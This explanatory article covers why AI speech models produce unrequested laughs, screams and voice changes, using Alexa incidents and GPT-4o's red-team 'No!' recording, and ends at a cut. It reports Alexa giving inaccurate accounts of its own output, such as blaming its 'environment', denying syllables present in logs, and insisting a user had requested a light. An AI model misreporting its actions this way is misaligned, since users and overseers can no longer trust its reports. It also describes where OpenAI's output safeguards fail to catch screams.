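# Unrequested Emotional Sounds in AI Speech Models and Why They Are Hard to Predict or Control

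## How a speech model can produce sounds that nobody wrote

An unrequested vocalisation is a sound in an AI system's speech that neither the user nor the text to be spoken called for, such as a laugh, a gasp, a scream, a hum or a sudden change of voice. In June 2026, for example, a family asked Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo loudspeakers, to count from 1 to 40. The video they posted on Reddit has guttural noises and breathing between the numbers. Android Authority's *Alexa is scaring the heck out of one family* reports that the user claimed to have got the same result at least ten times, but that the outlet's staff could not reproduce it. Amazon later traced the sounds to its text-to-speech engine, which turns written text into spoken audio. The company said the engine handled responses of normal length well but that long sequential output, such as a list of numbers, could cause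 errors, according to Android Authority's *Alexa no longer sounds possessed, as Amazon fixes bizarre noises* (2026).

The numbers from 1 to 40 contain no groan, so by Amazon's account the sound arose between the text and the loudspeaker. A groan is a nonverbal vocalisation, meaning a human vocal sound that is not a word, such as a laugh, sigh, cough or scream. Prosody is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and pace of spoken words. *NonverbalTTS* (Borisov, Spirin and Diatlova, 2025), a collection of recordings for training speech models, also separates the two. A system can get either wrong, by adding a gasp to a sentence or by reading the right words in a tone of panic.

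### Three designs for a system that talks

A cascaded voice system runs three models in sequence. One transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech model reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, according to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a newer generation of voice models. OpenAI says that this design made responses slow and lost information between one model and the next. According to *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024), text loses whatever people don't write down, such as a speaker's emotion and accent or the noises in the room.

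Chaining a language model to a text-to-speech model makes a strange sound easier to trace, because an engineer can compare the audio with the language model's finished script. If the audio contains a laugh that isn't in the script, the laugh came from the text-to-speech model or a later step, such as the playback software.

A strange sound can also originate in the text that the voice reads. In the autumn of 2026, Alexa users reported that the assistant got stuck on the word "la" and repeated it for several minutes (McNeal, 2026, *Amazon Alexa won't stop saying 'lalala' and users are creeped out*). The syllables also appear in the users' conversation logs, according to Phonandroid's *Alexa d'Amazon répète « la la la » en boucle sans raison*. This suggests that the language model wrote them and the voice read them out, although no user had asked for them. The logs do not prove this, because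 a system could also log a transcript of audio it had already produced. Amazon confirmed a bug but gave no cause.

A turn-based speech-to-speech model replaces the chain with one model that takes in audio and produces audio, answering after the user stops speaking. OpenAI gives ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode as an example. Because the same model produces both the words and how they sound, a laugh or a shout can occur at any point in an answer, and there may be no separate script to check it against. An unprompted "No!" in a test recording of Advanced Voice Mode came from a model of this kind. The system treats silence as a sign that the user has finished, and OpenAI acknowledges that the system could mistake a brief pause or background noise for the end of a turn and interrupt the user.

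A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time. Moshi, which the Kyutai laboratory released in 2024, is an open example with a detailed published description. Défossez and colleagues write that it always generates sound, "either speech or silence". When Moshi stays quiet while the user talks, it is still producing codes that decode into a nearly silent waveform, and at every step it could instead produce codes for a breath, an "mhmm" or a word. OpenAI says that GPT-Live, its full-duplex model, decides many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause or interrupt. A full-duplex model can therefore make a sound that is not in the text during the user's turn as well as during its own answer.

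Moshi produces text alongside its audio. *RetroThinker* (2026), a paper on speech language models, describes how at each step the model takes in three streams (the user's audio, its own text and its own audio), predicts the next piece of text, and then predicts the audio for that moment. Kyutai calls the text stream the "inner monologue". It makes the speech much more coherent but doesn't fully determine the sound. In English conversation, about 65% of the positions in the text stream hold only padding, which is filler for the time when a word is still sounding or no new word has begun. The model still has to produce audio at those positions.

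### From sound to audio tokens

A language model predicts items from a fixed list, but sound does not come in that form. A digital recording is a series of measurements of a waveform, 24,000 a second in Moshi's case. For *Neural audio codecs*, a tutorial from Kyutai, Volhejn (2025) trained a small model to predict such measurements one at a time, using 1,000 hours of audiobooks recorded at 16,000 measurements a second. Each prediction was based on at most the previous 2,048 measurements, which cover 128 milliseconds, less than the length of most words. The model produced babble in a voice that kept changing.

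The standard remedy is a neural audio codec, a pair of networks of which one compresses sound into codes and the other turns the codes back into sound. These codes are the audio tokens. Moshi's codec, Mimi, works as follows:

1. The encoder takes 80 milliseconds of sound, or 1,920 measurements, and compresses them into a list of 512 numbers. Each such slice is a frame, and a second contains 12.5 frames.
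2. A codebook holds 2,048 patterns, each with its own index number. The codec finds the pattern closest to the frame and keeps only the index number, which is the token.
3. One codebook would be too coarse, so Mimi uses eight. The first gives a token that mainly records what the voice is saying. The other seven work on the same frame in a chain: one records the closest pattern, the next records the error that is left over, and so on down to fine detail.
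4. The decoder adds the eight patterns together and turns the sum back into 80 milliseconds of audio.

In Moshi, Mimi passes the model eight tokens of the user's audio at each frame and decodes eight tokens of the model's own, according to *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025). At 12.5 frames a second, that is 100 tokens a second for each side of the conversation. A five-minute call therefore has 3,750 frames and 30,000 tokens per side, or 60,000 tokens in total. The audio is still severely compressed. Choosing one code out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so 100 tokens a second take 1,100 bits, which matches the rate of 1.1 kilobits per second in Kyutai's *Model Card for Mimi*.

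Text is far more compact. Défossez and colleagues estimate that English speech needs three or four text tokens a second, which would be 900 to 1,200 for the same five minutes. The model therefore has to produce 25 to 33 audio tokens for every text token. Some of these encode the words, while the rest determine the voice, pitch, pace, room acoustics and anything else a microphone could have picked up. A cough is made of the same kinds of token as a vowel, so developers have no separate channel for coughs that they could turn off.

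### How the model picks the next sound

Moshi produces its tokens by autoregressive generation, which means one step at a time, with each step depending on the steps before it. At every step the model gives each candidate token a score. The softmax formula then converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of candidate i, exp is the exponential function, and the sum in the denominator runs over all candidates, so the probabilities add to 1. T is the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely candidates more or less probable. The system draws one candidate at random according to these probabilities and feeds it back into the model as part of the input for the next step.

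An invented example shows the effect of temperature. Suppose a voice has just said "so I missed the train", and only four sounds can follow: the next word, a short pause, an audible breath or a laugh. (A real model has thousands of codes, and a laugh takes many codes in a row.) Their scores, in that order, are 4, 3, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 84.8, so the probability of a laugh is 2.7 divided by 84.8, or 3.2%. At a temperature of 0.5, dividing by T doubles every score before the exponential function is applied, which widens the gaps between the candidates.

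| Next sound | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 4 | 64.4% | 86.5% |
| Short pause | 3 | 23.7% | 11.7% |
| Audible breath | 2 | 8.7% | 1.6% |
| Laugh | 1 | 3.2% | 0.2% |

The lower temperature makes the laugh about fifteen times rarer but does not rule it out. A low temperature can also make a laugh more likely, because it strengthens whatever preference the scores already contain. If something earlier in the conversation had raised the laugh's score from 1 to 5, the laugh would be the most likely choice, with a probability of 64% at a temperature of 1 and 86% at 0.5. To prevent that laugh, a developer would have to change the scores, which come from training.

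Small probabilities also add up over a call. Suppose a laugh had a one-in-a-million chance of starting at each of the 3,750 frames in a five-minute call. About one call in 267 would then contain a laugh. Someone who listened to a hundred calls would more likely than not hear none, while a million calls would contain about 3,700 laughs. These are large services. OpenAI says that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. The calculation assumes the same chance at every frame, but in real models the chance depends on everything the model has heard and produced so far. The sounds are therefore harder to predict than they would be if the chance were constant, because the risk may be concentrated in a few unusual conversations that no tester happens to try.

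Each draw also influences the next ones. In recordings of people, the start of a laugh is usually followed by more laughter. A model that has learned this pattern will tend to finish a laugh once it has drawn the beginning of one, so a single improbable token can lead to a second or two of sound. The same applies to errors. Volhejn's small audiobook model often fell into what he calls a "crackling mode" and seemed unable to get out of it, presumably because recent crackle made more crackle the most likely continuation.

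### One sentence, many deliveries

A speech model can give a laugh a noticeable probability even when the text contains no laugh, partly because text doesn't specify how it should be spoken. A speaker can say "You came back" with relief, with suspicion, as a plain report, or with a laugh in the middle, and all of these are correct readings. An actor works out from the scene which one fits. A speech model has the text and perhaps some of the conversation, but it still has to produce a particular pitch, pace and tone. Averaging the possible readings would not help, because nobody speaks in a blend of a laughing voice and a suspicious one.

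Volhejn took a recording, kept only the tokens from Mimi's first codebook (which mainly record what the speaker is saying) and had a model fill in the other tokens. Two runs produced the same words in completely different voices. Written text leaves out at least as much because, as Volhejn notes, text tokens contain no information about voice, intonation, timing or emotion. The model has to get all of that elsewhere, mostly from its training recordings.

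Those recordings are full of sounds that are not words. Kyutai trained Moshi first on 7 million hours of audio, most of it containing English speech, and later on 2,000 hours of telephone calls from the Fisher collection, in which pairs of strangers talk about a set topic. Borisov and colleagues point out that Fisher's annotations include laughter, sighs and throat clearing. To build their own data set, they searched two other collections, one of clips from YouTube interviews and one of expressive studio speech, and had people check the results. In about 17 hours of selected clips, they counted 3,612 breaths, 1,018 laughs, 388 sniffs, 233 coughs and 145 sighs, along with rarer sounds. Because they chose clips that contained such sounds, the counts are a poor guide to how often people laugh in ordinary talk, but they do give an idea of the proportions, with breaths far more common than any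 other sound.

Transcripts of training speech often omit nonverbal sounds. Borisov and colleagues give the example of Emilia, a collection of over 101,000 hours of spontaneous speech that is rich in these sounds but doesn't mark them in its transcripts. A text-to-speech model might be trained on one recording of "I have no idea" that ends with a laugh and another that doesn't, both with the same transcript. From such pairs, the model can learn that a laugh sometimes follows the sentence, but not when, because nothing in the text indicates it. The model may then add a laugh when it generates the sentence, and a developer who wants to prevent this has no tag to remove from the text.

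An experiment by the chip maker Nvidia gives more direct evidence that the human recordings are the source. In *NVIDIA PersonaPlex*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues further trained Moshi on 1,217 hours of real Fisher calls and 2,250 hours of synthetic conversations voiced by a text-to-speech system. The synthetic conversations covered many roles and situations, but their audio lacked the behavioural richness of the real calls. The model learned to follow its assigned roles from the synthetic data. As the team intended, it also picked up the speech patterns of the Fisher callers, including their backchannels, the short sounds such as "uh-huh" that show a listener is paying attention.

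A speech model can also learn things from recordings that nobody wanted it to learn. One of Volhejn's later models, trained on 10,000 hours of audiobooks, would recite the public-domain notice that opens LibriVox recordings, including an invented title and reader. While continuing a poem, it once said that the poem had ended, added a copyright disclaimer and carried on in a different voice. Volhejn attributes the change of voice to his training data, which he prepared by shuffling clips from different audiobooks and joining them end to end. A model can also learn to produce background noise from its training recordings, because a codec has to encode whatever is in the signal. Défossez and colleagues list arbitrary "acoustic conditions", along with emotions and voices, among the things that Moshi can generate.

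Developers can narrow this range afterwards. For Moshi's last stage of training, Kyutai used synthetic conversations in which the model's side always had the voice of one actor, who had recorded monologues in more than 70 speaking styles. Défossez and colleagues report that this alone made Moshi almost certain to keep that voice. The result concerns only whose voice the model uses, so it does not show that laughs or gasps are equally easy to restrict. The same stage also deliberately widened the emotional range, with conversations in which the user asks for an angry voice or for a pirate.

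### Three kinds of unrequested sound

A report of a "scream" may refer to any of three different events. One is a signal breakdown, in which the tokens no longer form a pattern that resembles human speech and the decoder turns them into crackle, buzzing or a screech. Volhejn's crackling model is a clear example. An even smaller model of his, also trained on audiobooks, was prone to screeches that he describes as "nightmare fuel". A listener may well mistake such a noise for a scream, although the model has not reproduced anyone's scream. An AI avatar called Emma stopped speaking coherently and shrieked when a user asked it to repeat the letter "A" 100 times. This may also have been a signal breakdown, but Hindustan Times' *AI avatar Emma malfunctions in spooky video* notes that the precise cause is unconfirmed.

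A misplaced human sound is well formed but does not belong where it occurs, such as a convincing laugh in the middle of a weather forecast, an intake of breath before a number, or a few words in somebody else's voice. The codec and decoder have worked properly, but the system has selected the wrong sound. Audio quality checks do little to detect this fault because the audio quality is good. A developer has to examine the training recordings, their transcripts and how the system samples its tokens.

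The last of the three is an expressive habit that the maker intended but the user doesn't want. OpenAI designed GPT-Live to say "mhmm" and "yeah" while the user is talking, as a sign of attention. A user who finds this irritating hears an unrequested sound, but OpenAI has no malfunction to fix. The disagreement is about style, and a setting or a different default might resolve it.

It is often hard to tell from a recording which of these has happened. One user who heard Alexa's "la la la" wrote on Reddit, as Phonandroid reported, that the voice seemed to stop and catch its breath four times in under three minutes. Each breath alone would be a well-formed human sound, but the repetition around the breaths looks more like a system stuck in a loop. Sound quality is a clue to the mechanism, but to learn more, an investigator needs the text the system was given, the tokens it produced and the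 settings in use, which usually only the maker has.

A sound of distress from a speech model is not evidence that the model is in distress. Listeners can learn something from a human scream because they know why people scream. A speech model can produce a scream because its training recordings contained screams, or because it generated faulty tokens that the decoder turned into a harsh noise. Neither explanation requires distress, and the recording would sound the same either way. Volhejn's screeching model was smaller than a 151-million-parameter network that could not produce a single intelligible word.

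A system's own explanation of the sounds is no better as evidence, because it is also generated output. When the family in the counting case asked about the guttural noises, one of Alexa's replies attributed them to something in the "environment". Phonandroid reports that in the "la la la" case, Alexa said it had reviewed its conversation logs and found no such sounds, although users who opened the logs could see the syllables there.

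## Alexa's laugh in 2018 and its guttural sounds in 2026

In early 2018, before the counting incident, Echo loudspeakers in a number of homes alarmed their owners by laughing, apparently at random. Alexa laughed because Amazon had programmed it to laugh on command. The family that recorded guttural sounds in June 2026 apparently had Alexa+, which Amazon describes as its "next-generation assistant powered by generative AI". Amazon has explained the laugh more fully than the guttural sounds. It named the phrase that triggered the laugh, but for the guttural sounds it named only the component that failed and the kind of text that caused trouble, and did not explain how the failure produced the sounds.

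### The laugh of 2018

*Alexa's Monstrous Agency*, a scholarly article on horror stories about voice assistants, traces the incident to 21 February 2018, when a Twitter user posted a seven-second clip and wrote that an Echo in a dark kitchen had laughed "with no trigger". In the clip a voice calls out "Alexa replay", so the recording may contain a requested repeat of the laugh rather than the original.

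More reports followed in early March. NPR (2018) quoted a Reddit user who had been asking Alexa to turn off some lights that kept coming back on. After the third request, Alexa stopped responding and laughed. Other owners said they had not spoken to the device. One of them tweeted on 1 March, in a post reproduced in Language Log's *Alexa laughs*, that the Echo had not chimed as it would have if someone had woken it by accident.

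An Amazon spokesperson responded on 7 March that in rare circumstances Alexa could mistakenly hear the phrase "Alexa, laugh". Bloomberg's *Amazon Says It Has Fixed Randomly Laughing Alexa Speakers* (2018) reported that this was an ordinary command, which Alexa was normally programmed to answer with a chuckle. By this account, the fault lay in speech recognition, and the rest of the system worked as designed when it played the laugh.

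The owner who made the request about the lights had presumably woken the device on purpose, so the software only had to mistake it for "laugh". "Lights" and "laugh" begin with the same consonant, which makes the mistake plausible, although Amazon did not comment on that case. In a silent kitchen, the software would have had to mistake a background noise for the wake word "Alexa" and then mistake whatever followed for "laugh".

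Amazon disabled "Alexa, laugh" and replaced it with "Alexa, can you laugh?", which the spokesperson said was less likely to have false positives, meaning detections of a command that nobody gave. The longer phrase helps because a stray sound has to match more syllables. If, hypothetically, a stray sound had a 1 in 100 chance of passing for any given syllable, it would pass for "laugh" 1 time in 100, but for the three syllables of "can you laugh" 1 time in a million (100 × 100 × 100). The real gain would be smaller because recognition software favours words that commonly occur together, so the three chances are not independent.

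Amazon also changed the response so that Alexa would say "Sure, I can laugh" before laughing. An owner would then at least know that the device was answering a command. Bloomberg reported that by late that day, Amazon said it had deployed an update that fixed the problem.

Amazon's explanation fits some reports better than others. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon confirms Alexa is randomly laughing at Echo users* (2018) pointed out that the company had not explained why Alexa misheard the phrase, or why some devices laughed without any voice prompt. Fortune (2018) quoted an owner whose app gave no indication that the Echo had detected a command. The owner said the laugh sounded canned but was not Alexa's usual one. If the app listed every command, something other than a misheard command caused that laugh. The owner, who had tried to link a Fire TV to the Echo, at first suspected that the TV was sending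 it audio. Amazon found one way an Echo could laugh unprompted, and it accounts well for the incident with the lights, but it is unknown whether it accounts for every laugh.

### The guttural sounds of 2026

The counting began as a bedtime routine. TechRadar's *Is your Amazon Echo haunted?* reports that Alexa was counting in Spanish while two five-year-olds listened, and that the parent then got the same sounds from a second Echo in another room. A defect in one loudspeaker is therefore an unlikely cause. The family unplugged its Echos and told Amazon. A second Reddit user described a similar experience, though Android Authority cautioned that a couple of reports hardly proved a broader problem. Phonandroid's *Alexa : Amazon corrige le bug des respirations effrayantes* reports that some people online accused the family of staging the video for attention.

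The parent reproduced the sounds at least ten times and Android Authority's staff never did, but both reports can be true because the family's figure leaves out how many attempts they made. If the fault occurred in one count out of ten, a journalist who tried ten times would still have a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of hearing nothing odd. If the sounds came nearly every time in that house, something there must have differed from the journalists' set-up. One possible difference is language, since the staff may have asked for the count in English. They may also have been using the older Alexa, as the article refers only to their "Alexa-powered devices".

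Before Amazon replied, commentators suspected that Alexa+'s livelier speech was the cause. Android Authority reported a theory that blamed either Alexa+'s expressive voice styles or the counting, but said it was unconfirmed. TechRadar's writer thought the cause was almost certainly a bug in Alexa+ and suggested that its more expressive design had gone too far. Amazon lets customers choose between four personality styles (Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy), but neither article reports which one the family used.

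On 2 July Amazon blamed the text-to-speech engine's handling of long sequences and told Android Authority that it was deploying a fix. The outlet added that Alexa eventually skipped some numbers and repeated others as it counted. This fits Amazon's explanation, because a speech engine that loses its place in a text can skip or repeat words as well as insert noises. But the counting errors could also have come from a language model that wrote the numbers out wrongly. Determining which happened would require seeing the script that the engine received.

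Amazon's explanation supports the part of the theory about counting but does not mention the expressive voices. Phonandroid noted that the company did not explain why the fault produced such disturbing sounds. The engine's expressiveness may have shaped the sounds without triggering the fault. A model trained only on clean, flat reading might have produced a buzz or a stutter instead of a breath. This is a guess, because Amazon has not described how it trained the engine.

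### What an engineer can look up

Amazon could fix the 2018 laugh within a day of confirming it because the laugh was a scripted response to a command. A scripted system works roughly like a table that pairs each command it recognises with a response. When it gives the wrong response, an engineer can look up which command the software detected and listen to the recording that triggered it. Deleting that command from the table then prevents any mishearing of the phrase from setting off the laugh. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describe the records that such a search would use. The device sends a recording of each request to Amazon's cloud, where software transcribes it, and Amazon may also keep records of the actions Alexa took in response.

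These records also helped Amazon explain a more serious misfire in May 2018, when an Echo recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of the owner's contacts. Fortune (2018) reported that the owner, Danielle, called Amazon and said an engineer told her the logs showed exactly what she had described. The Echo had mistaken background words for a request to send a message. According to the company's statement, quoted in Chacksfield's *Alexa did send a private conversation to a random person*, Alexa then asked aloud "To whom?" and interpreted the background conversation as a name in the contact list. It asked for confirmation of the name and interpreted more conversation as "right". At every step the software had matched a sound to an expected answer, so Amazon could identify which match was wrong.

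A generated groan has no such entry. Amazon has not published the design of its new engine, but the codec of Moshi, Kyutai's open model, gives an idea of how many sound sequences are possible. It uses eight tokens per frame, which allows 2,048⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, combinations for each frame, and a one-second groan lasts 12 or 13 frames. A vast number of different sequences would sound like a groan, so blocking the one in the family's video would not block the others.

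Engineers can often regenerate the same audio from a generative system if they log the text, the model version, the sampling settings and the random seed (the number from which the computer derives its random draws). They can then find the token where the speech went wrong. But they can't tell from the log why the model gave that token enough probability to be drawn, because the cause is spread across the very large number of values the model learned in training.

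The repair is less direct as a result. A developer can retrain the model, change the sampling settings or avoid problem inputs, for instance by sending a long count to the engine in batches of ten numbers. Amazon has not said what it did. The repair is also harder to check. Anyone could test the 2018 fix by saying "Alexa, laugh" once. To test the 2026 fix, Amazon would have to generate many counts in different languages and voices, along with other long lists. Even if none contained the sounds, the test would only put an upper limit on how often the fault occurs.

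Scripted systems are also partly unpredictable. Some owners heard Alexa laugh at night, and nobody could predict when the software would next mishear a noise. But Amazon knew in advance every response that a mishearing could trigger, and it could remove any it didn't want. With generated speech, both the timing and the sound itself are unpredictable.

Three months after the counting fix, Amazon was working on another fix, for the repeated "la la la". PCW Plus' *Percekig csak lalalázott az Alexa, az Amazon már javítja a hibát* reports that, according to Amazon, the fault affected a small share of Alexa+ users, and that the company did not say when the fix would be finished. Some users blamed a recent update, as McNeal reported, but Amazon has not confirmed this. Nothing so far connects the singing with the guttural sounds, so the singing is not evidence that the July fix failed. Heute's *Alexa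 singt "lalala"* suggested that users could switch back to the classic Alexa to be sure of avoiding the singing.

### Alexa's explanations of its own sounds

According to Amazon's account of the counting fault, Alexa was wrong to blame its "environment" for the guttural noises. If a language model writes the script and a separate engine voices it, the language model's record of the conversation contains the numbers but not the groan. When a user asks about the groan, the model therefore has no record of it to check and is likely to generate whatever answer sounds plausible in that conversation. Even if Alexa had correctly blamed its text-to-speech engine, its answer would hardly have been better evidence, because it would have been right by luck unless Amazon had connected it to the engine's error reports.

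Access to records does not guarantee a correct answer either. One user was talking with Alexa about building a Star Trek-themed area in Second Life, an online virtual world, when the assistant stopped mid-sentence and began repeating "la." PCW Plus reports that Alexa's later replies suggested another source of sound or a mishearing, although the repetition appeared in the transcript of the conversation. TecnoAndroid's *Alexa ripete la la la senza motivo* describes an exchange in which Alexa said that its recent activity history contained no routine (a series of actions that an owner sets up in advance) or communication with those words. This wording suggests that the software may have searched a list of actions and messages that did not include the assistant's own speech. Amazon has not confirmed this, and the reply may equally have involved no search at all.

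Heute reports that Alexa started talking by itself two minutes after another user had finished a conversation about skincare. After a few sensible words, it sang "la" for ten minutes. Heute also reports that when an affected user played the singing back to Alexa, the assistant could not detect it. In a cascaded system, this could happen because speech recognition designed to find requests discards a string of sung syllables before anything reaches the language model.

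Alexa+ has also made the opposite error, describing an event for which no record exists. In January 2026, it switched on a light and then told the user that they had asked for it. Android Authority's *Alexa Plus attempts to gaslight user* reports that the assistant kept claiming this despite having no record of a recent voice command. Other users described similar experiences, according to TechRadar. The replies can be explained without the intention to deceive that "gaslight" implies. A language model that generates a likely answer to "Why did you turn on the light?" may well produce "You asked me to", because assistants normally turn on lights when asked.

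These exchanges show that Alexa can persist in a confident explanation that contradicts the record. They can't be used to estimate how often its explanations are wrong, because they became news for being so strange. An owner trying to trace a sound will learn more from a recording of it and the transcript in the app than from questioning the device.

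## ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, 2024 to 2025: the "No!" recording and the sounds users reported

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a report on the safety testing of the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, includes a recording in which the model bursts out "No!" and then continues in a voice that resembles the tester's. OpenAI published the report on 8 August 2024, when only a small group of paying users had the voice mode. Unlike the Alexa recordings, which came from customers, this one came from OpenAI itself, which also described some of the circumstances in which the model had imitated people.

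The tester was a red teamer, someone a developer asks to provoke failures before release. OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers between early March and late June 2024. They tested a series of versions, from early ones still in development to final candidates in the iPhone app. OpenAI does not identify the version in the clip, so the recording shows what GPT-4o could do at some point in its development, possibly before most of the safeguards existed.

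The clip contains two errors, an interjection nobody asked for and a change in the model's voice. OpenAI discusses the change of voice, partly because a system that copies speakers could help fraudsters impersonate people, but the company does not explain the "No!".

### Noise and unfinished turns

OpenAI writes that the model imitated users' voices in "rare instances" but does not give the number of instances or conversations. A note adds that OpenAI correlated some instances with short, often inaudible messages from the user. People often produce such messages in noisy places, for example when using voice mode hands-free while driving, or when they cough. OpenAI also notes that spoken conversations need more turns than typed ones, and that these turns are more often cut short or malformed. A PDF version of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) mentions the rare instances but omits the "No!"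 caption and the note about noise.

The correlation covers only some of the cases, and OpenAI does not claim that noise caused the imitation or say whether the "No!" recording was noisy. heise online's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests* reported a suspicion from the technology site Ars Technica that background noise could have triggered the behaviour in a way that resembles a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input to override the developer's own. The comparison is loose, because a cough contains no instructions and may cause trouble just by making it harder for the model to predict who speaks next.

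### Why the model might continue the wrong person

OpenAI says it put a sample of GPT-4o's authorised voice in the system message, the instructions that come before the conversation. It also says that in the training examples that taught the model how to answer, the ideal answers used the voice in the sample. OpenAI has not published how GPT-4o represents sound or separates one speaker from another, so the rest of the explanation is inference.

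By the time the model answers, its neural network has received at least two voices as audio, the sample's and the user's. The model has to answer in the sample's voice, which it received first, and not the user's. OpenAI describes voice generation as including the ability to generate a voice from a short input clip. A spoken question is also a short clip, so a model that can copy an actor's voice from a sample can presumably copy a user's voice from a question.

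Training on ordinary recordings of conversation would also make the model more likely to continue speaking as the user. When one person on a recording stops talking, the next sound may come from the other person or, just as easily, from the same person after a pause, and the model learns both possibilities. Later training on ideal answers teaches it that the assistant always speaks after the user. That training probably works best when the user's turn resembles the training examples, with a complete question and a clear end, which half a second of road noise does not.

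To illustrate how much a broken turn could matter, suppose, using invented numbers, that training has made the assistant's voice 999 times as likely as the user's to follow a user's turn. Suppose also that a fragment cut off mid-word is 500 times as common before the same speaker continues as before the other speaker takes over. A model that combined the two would reduce the odds in favor of the assistant's voice from 999:1 to 999:500. The chance that it would continue in the user's voice would rise from 0.1% to 33%.

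The same mechanism could account for the "No!". OpenAI's caption to the clip describes an outburst of "No!", after which the model "begins continuing the sentence" in a voice similar to the user's. A recorded argument can follow the same pattern, with one person cutting in with "No!" before the other resumes the sentence. If GPT-4o was continuing the conversation as though it were a two-person recording, it could have produced both speakers. Nothing OpenAI has published confirms this, and the interjection and the change of voice could have had separate causes.

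### Preset voices and a classifier that ends the conversation

In response, OpenAI restricted the product to preset voices that it had created with voice actors, and trained the model on ideal answers in those voices. It also built an output classifier, a second model that checks the generated audio while the first is speaking. If the voice does not match the chosen preset, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model", so the classifier is meant to catch what training did not remove.

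The classifier's published results consist of two measures:

precision = correct alarms / all alarms

recall = correct alarms / all real deviations

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

In OpenAI's tests, about 4 of every 100 alarms in English were false, and about 5 of every 100 in other languages. OpenAI writes that the classifier caught 100% of "meaningful" deviations from the system voice in the test set (a recall of 1.0), but it doesn't define "meaningful" or give the number of samples. The samples included other preset voices, various human voices, and clips in which the model had used a voice from its prompt. In daily use, the share of alarms that are false would depend on how rare real deviations are.

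heise online reported that the risk of imitation was higher in languages other than English, but OpenAI's table has the same recall for both groups. OpenAI's concern was that its moderation may cut off more conversations than necessary when people do not speak English. The difference between 0.96 and 0.95 looks too small to justify much concern. However, the second figure pools a sample from roughly the 20 most-spoken languages, and OpenAI cautions that they will not all perform the same. A poor result in one language could disappear in the average.

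The classifier also needs some speech before it can identify the voice. GPT-4o answered in 320 milliseconds on average, and it would have been slower if OpenAI had held back each answer until the check was complete. A listener may therefore hear a syllable or two in the wrong voice before the conversation ends. OpenAI does not report how long the classifier takes.

### Filters for music and for words

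To avoid reproducing copyrighted songs, OpenAI built separate filters to detect and block music. For the alpha, the first limited release of Advanced Voice Mode, it also instructed the model not to sing at all. These measures may also have stopped some unrequested singing, although instructing a language model not to do something only makes it less likely.

OpenAI also ran a moderation model over transcripts of what users said and what GPT-4o answered, and blocked certain severe categories of content. For erotic and violent speech, it checked the transcript of the user's request. OpenAI notes that it did not design its measures against such speech to cover nonverbal vocalisations or sound effects, such as a moan, a scream or gunshots. It also reports some evidence that GPT-4o refused requests for sound effects more generally, but refusing requests does not prevent a scream that nobody asked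 for.

The table below shows how each safeguard might apply to such a scream. The descriptions of what each safeguard examines come from OpenAI, but the last column is inference because OpenAI reports no test of this case.

| Safeguard | What it examines | Likely effect on an unrequested scream in the preset voice |
|---|---|---|
| Voice classifier | Whether the speaker matches the preset voice | None, unless the scream no longer sounds like that speaker |
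| Music filters | Whether the output contains music | None, though they might stop singing |
| Moderation of transcripts | The words of the user and the model | None, because a scream contains no words |
| Filter for erotic and violent speech | The words of the user's request | None if the request was harmless |

Most of OpenAI's tests had a similar gap. The company turned existing written tests into speech with Voice Engine, its text-to-speech system, played the speech to GPT-4o and scored only the text of the answers. It scored the audio itself only when it had to, as in tests for the change of voice. OpenAI acknowledges that transcripts can miss background noises and sound effects, and that synthetic questions may not represent users' intonation, background noise or several people talking at once. These limits are serious because OpenAI itself has linked a fault to noisy input. It also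 had anecdotal evidence that poor audio, background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safety behaviour, but that evidence was about safety in general rather than stray sounds.

### Static, a gasp and a distorted voice

Early users were mostly impressed by how human the voice sounded. VentureBeat's *Uncanny ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode is blowing minds* collected clips from the alpha, including one in which the model counts so fast that it seems to run out of breath. The model presumably learned to pause for air from recordings of people talking fast. VentureBeat presented the breath as a sign of expressiveness, though a user who wanted only the numbers might have reported it as a fault.

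In *ChatGPT Suddenly Starts Speaking in Terrifying Demon Voice*, Landymore quotes WIRED reporter Reece Rogers's account of white static that appeared several times during longer conversations in the alpha. Rogers also tried to get the model to make the sound of a balloon. It produced a loud pop, then a gasp he had not asked for. People often gasp when a balloon bursts, so a model that continues recordings could easily add a gasp after the pop. This explanation is a guess about a single incident, but it doesn't require a malfunction in the audio. The static is harder to interpret because either background noise in the training recordings or a fault in the decoder could have caused it.

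In the spring of 2025, a Reddit user posted a recording in which ChatGPT, using the preset voice "Sol", explains a calculation about download speeds. Landymore describes a crackle that gradually builds until the voice is screeching and barely intelligible. Disotto, in *ChatGPT started speaking like a demon mid-conversation*, gives the app version as v1.2025.098 and reports that TechRadar's staff could not reproduce the fault. If the last three digits count the days of the year, that version dates from 8 April. Neither article gives a confirmed cause.

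The gradual build-up suggests a signal breakdown like the "crackling mode" of Volhejn's small audiobook model. People usually scream suddenly, but this voice deteriorated while it was still explaining a calculation. The recording alone is not enough to rule out a fault in the app or the phone. If OpenAI still had the tokens for that answer, an engineer could decode them again. Clean audio would suggest a fault in the app, the phone or the connection, while the same screech would suggest one in the model or its decoder.

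Another user replied to the post, complaining of voices that changed every couple of paragraphs, and high-pitched whistles or screams followed by laughter. A signal breakdown explains the laughter less well, because a laugh has a recognisable human pattern. The two users may have run into different faults. Landymore also mentions that soon after the public release, people found they could get the voice mode to scream on command. Those screams were requested, but they show that the model could scream convincingly.

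### Screaming and singing during a reply

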